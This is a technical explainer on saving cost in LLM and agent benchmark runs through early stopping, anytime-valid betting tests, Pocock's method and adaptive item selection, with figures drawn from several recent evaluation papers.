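When items run in parallel, the first to finish may not be a random sample, even if the order was random, because quick items finish first and tend to be easier. If the team starts 100 items and stops when 50 have finished, the score on those 50 will probably be too high. The team can avoid this by starting items in small batches and counting a batch only when all of it has finished.

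Running cheap items first on purpose causes a similar problem. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed finished runs of four agents on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The cheapest quarter of the tasks cost 11.5% of a full run. But this order never included enough tasks from each of the benchmark's three domains, and it missed four of the five cases in which one agent truly led another by more than five points.

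### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A random order keeps the estimate unbiased at any stopping point fixed in advance, but stopping as soon as the results look convincing is still unsafe. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team checks once. If the team checks repeatedly and stops at the first significant result, chance fluctuations have more opportunities to cross the threshold, and the false-alarm rate rises to about 8% with two equally spaced checks, 14% with five and 19% with ten.

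*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured the effect in a simulation of six equally good models. Standard methods wrongly separated the models in 30% to 51% of runs with 200 checks, compared with 3.3% and 3.6% of runs with a single planned check, so the repeated checks caused the increase.

One remedy is to set the number of checks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. For five equally spaced checks, Pocock's method, which comes from clinical trials, tests at the 1.6% level each time to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. If the run never stops early, it needs about 23% more items than a run checked only at the end to have the same 80% chance of detecting a given difference.

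An anytime-valid test goes further and lets the team check after every item, without planning when to stop. One way to build such a test is to treat the evidence as winnings from a bet:

1. The team runs both prompts on the same items and looks only at the items where their results differ. If the edit changed nothing, each of these is equally likely to favour either prompt.
2. It starts with an imaginary capital of 1. Before each disagreement, it bets half its capital that the old prompt will do better. The capital grows by half if the bet is right and shrinks by half if it is wrong.
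3. It raises the alarm if the capital ever reaches 20.

If nothing has changed, the game is fair, and a balance that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, however often the team checks the results. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read stock charts, uses such a rule and notes that it stays valid even if a run ends because the budget has run out.

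Being able to stop at any time requires stronger evidence. Eight disagreements in a row in favour of the old prompt take the capital to 25.6 and trigger the alarm. If one disagreement goes the other way, ten in favour of the old prompt are needed. An ordinary one-sided test on a fixed number of disagreements would need only five out of five.

This test is valid even if the hard items go first, because every item is a fair bet when an edit changes nothing. An alarm shows that the new prompt has broken something, but not how far the full score has fallen. The team must not choose items using the same old results that it uses in the comparison. If it picks items because they passed last quarter and compares this week's results with that same run, every disagreement will count against the new prompt.

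Bayesian methods are another approach because their conclusions do not depend on why the run ended. But *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) warns that adaptive item selection, or a model that changes during the run, may invalidate the stopping decision.

### Choosing each item from the previous results

Adaptive tests use the results so far to choose the next item as well as to decide when to stop. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) borrows this approach from computerised school exams. Its method uses item response theory to estimate the model's ability after each answer, then selects the question with the most Fisher information at that ability. The next question is usually harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one.

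They tested it on six models, each saved at 61 to 94 points during training, using item data from 102 other models. To judge the rankings, they compared each model's rank on one benchmark with its rank on another that tests the same ability. With 50 random items and an ordinary pass rate, the ranks differed by 15.2 places on average. Estimating ability from random items reduced this to 11.1, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 8.8. Adaptive choice did more to smooth out random jumps between successive training points, reducing the measured variation from 15.7 to 6.5.

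The method can also stop once the ability estimate is precise enough. On one model, this took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. The method works less well on a new model that is stronger than all the earlier ones, because the items that no earlier model solved all have the same estimated difficulty. The gain for a weekly prompt edit is probably smaller than in these experiments. A model's ability changes a lot during training, while an edited agent usually stays near its old level, so the method would pick similar items every week.

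In *Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) aimed to predict the full score. They trained one network on earlier models' results to predict the missing results, and another to pick the prompt expected to improve those predictions most. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Prompts run | Random prompts, plain average | Random prompts, with prediction | Adaptive prompts, with prediction |
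|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 100 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 200 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| HELM-Lite | 200 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 100 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chatbot Arena | 40 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 |

On the first four benchmarks, prediction accounts for more of the improvement than adaptive choice. The adaptive prompts also need the prediction step, since on MMLU their plain average was off by 5.0 points, a larger error than with random prompts. When the new models came from different families, Li and colleagues needed more prompts to reach the same error.

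Adaptive choice has two drawbacks that random order avoids. The first is the waiting time described in the previous section. Choosing items in five batches of ten would shorten that ten-hour run considerably, though each batch would still take as long as its slowest item. The second is that versions are harder to compare, because two versions may answer different items. Ling and colleagues recommend in their survey that evaluators keep a complete log of which items each model received. The team's quarterly runs also make comparison easier, because they contain an old result for every item the method might choose.

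The ideal items for comparing two versions are those on which the versions disagree. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that finding such items can require generating both answers, which may be the expensive part.

Random choice is hard to beat when the stopping rule has to be valid. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) builds confidence sequences, which are error ranges that remain valid at every stopping point. It compares several ways of choosing the next question on synthetic data, and none was always best. When the ranges were based on betting, random choice was competitive throughout. If a method rarely selects some questions, those questions get large weights and the bets must stay small, so evidence builds up slowly.

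### Savings depend on the size of the difference

The savings from stopping early depend on how bad the new prompt is. Suppose 6% of items switch in each direction by chance, as in the earlier examples, and a bad prompt also breaks some items that used to pass. The table shows when the betting test would flag the new prompt if disagreements arrived at exactly their expected rates. The old results come from last quarter's run, so the team only needs to run the new prompt.

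| Fall in the score | Items before the alarm | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 16 | $26 |
| 30 points | 29 | $46 |
| 10 points | 129 | $206 |
| 5 points | about 1,000 | more than a full run |

Betting a smaller share of the capital would lower the last figure to about 400 items, or $640. With $80, the team can stop early only when the prompt is disastrous. If the prompt has changed nothing, the test will usually run until the $80 is spent.

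Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, found the same pattern in real results. They applied Pocock's method to 1,000 pairs of vision-language models, drawn from the top 50 on a public leaderboard. For pairs more than two points apart, stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the evaluation. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full set and often remained undecided even then.

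These percentages refer to a collection of about 14,400 questions. A saving of 60% still leaves about 5,760 questions, more than eleven times the team's full set. Arviv and colleagues also report that their method separated 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55%. This comparison favours their method because it could use all 14,400 questions when needed.

A team can also stop when further testing looks futile. In one experiment, a new model had to beat the current one by at least two points, and each run ended once the new model had done so or was unlikely to. Runs used 63% of the questions on average.

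Stopping early on clear cases saves the most evaluation when there are many candidates. *Rank Confidence Sequences* also used results from 395 models on MMLU to establish which belonged in the top three. This took 6.2% of the full evaluation for all 395, because most models were far from the top-three cutoff. For the twenty highest-scoring models alone, it took 31% of their full evaluation.

For agents, Huang looked for the smallest share of tasks that usually gives the same decision as a full run. The rule could leave a comparison undecided, but a share was sufficient only if at most 25% of comparisons were undecided and at most 5% of decisions in either direction were wrong. The columns show how far ahead one agent had to be to count as better.

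| Benchmark | Tasks | Any lead | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps) | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | about 500 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | 300 | more than 95% | 55% | 35% |

Running a quarter of the SWE-bench Verified tasks kept errors low but left 94% of the comparisons undecided when a lead of any size counted. Reporting only the error rate would have made the quarter run look excellent.

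The 90% figure probably overstates how many tasks are necessary. The rule estimates uncertainty by resampling the tasks seen so far, as if they came from an unlimited supply. Once 90% of a fixed set has run, only the remaining 10% can change the result, so the rule's error range is about three times too wide for predicting the result on the full set. Huang also required each software project to appear roughly in proportion to its size. Loosening that requirement by one task per project made 75% of SWE-bench Lite sufficient when a lead of any size counted.

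Even a less cautious rule would rarely settle a close comparison with 50 of 500 items. If the weekly run ends without a decision, the team should record the comparison as undecided and settle it with the next full run, or run more items if the choice can't wait.
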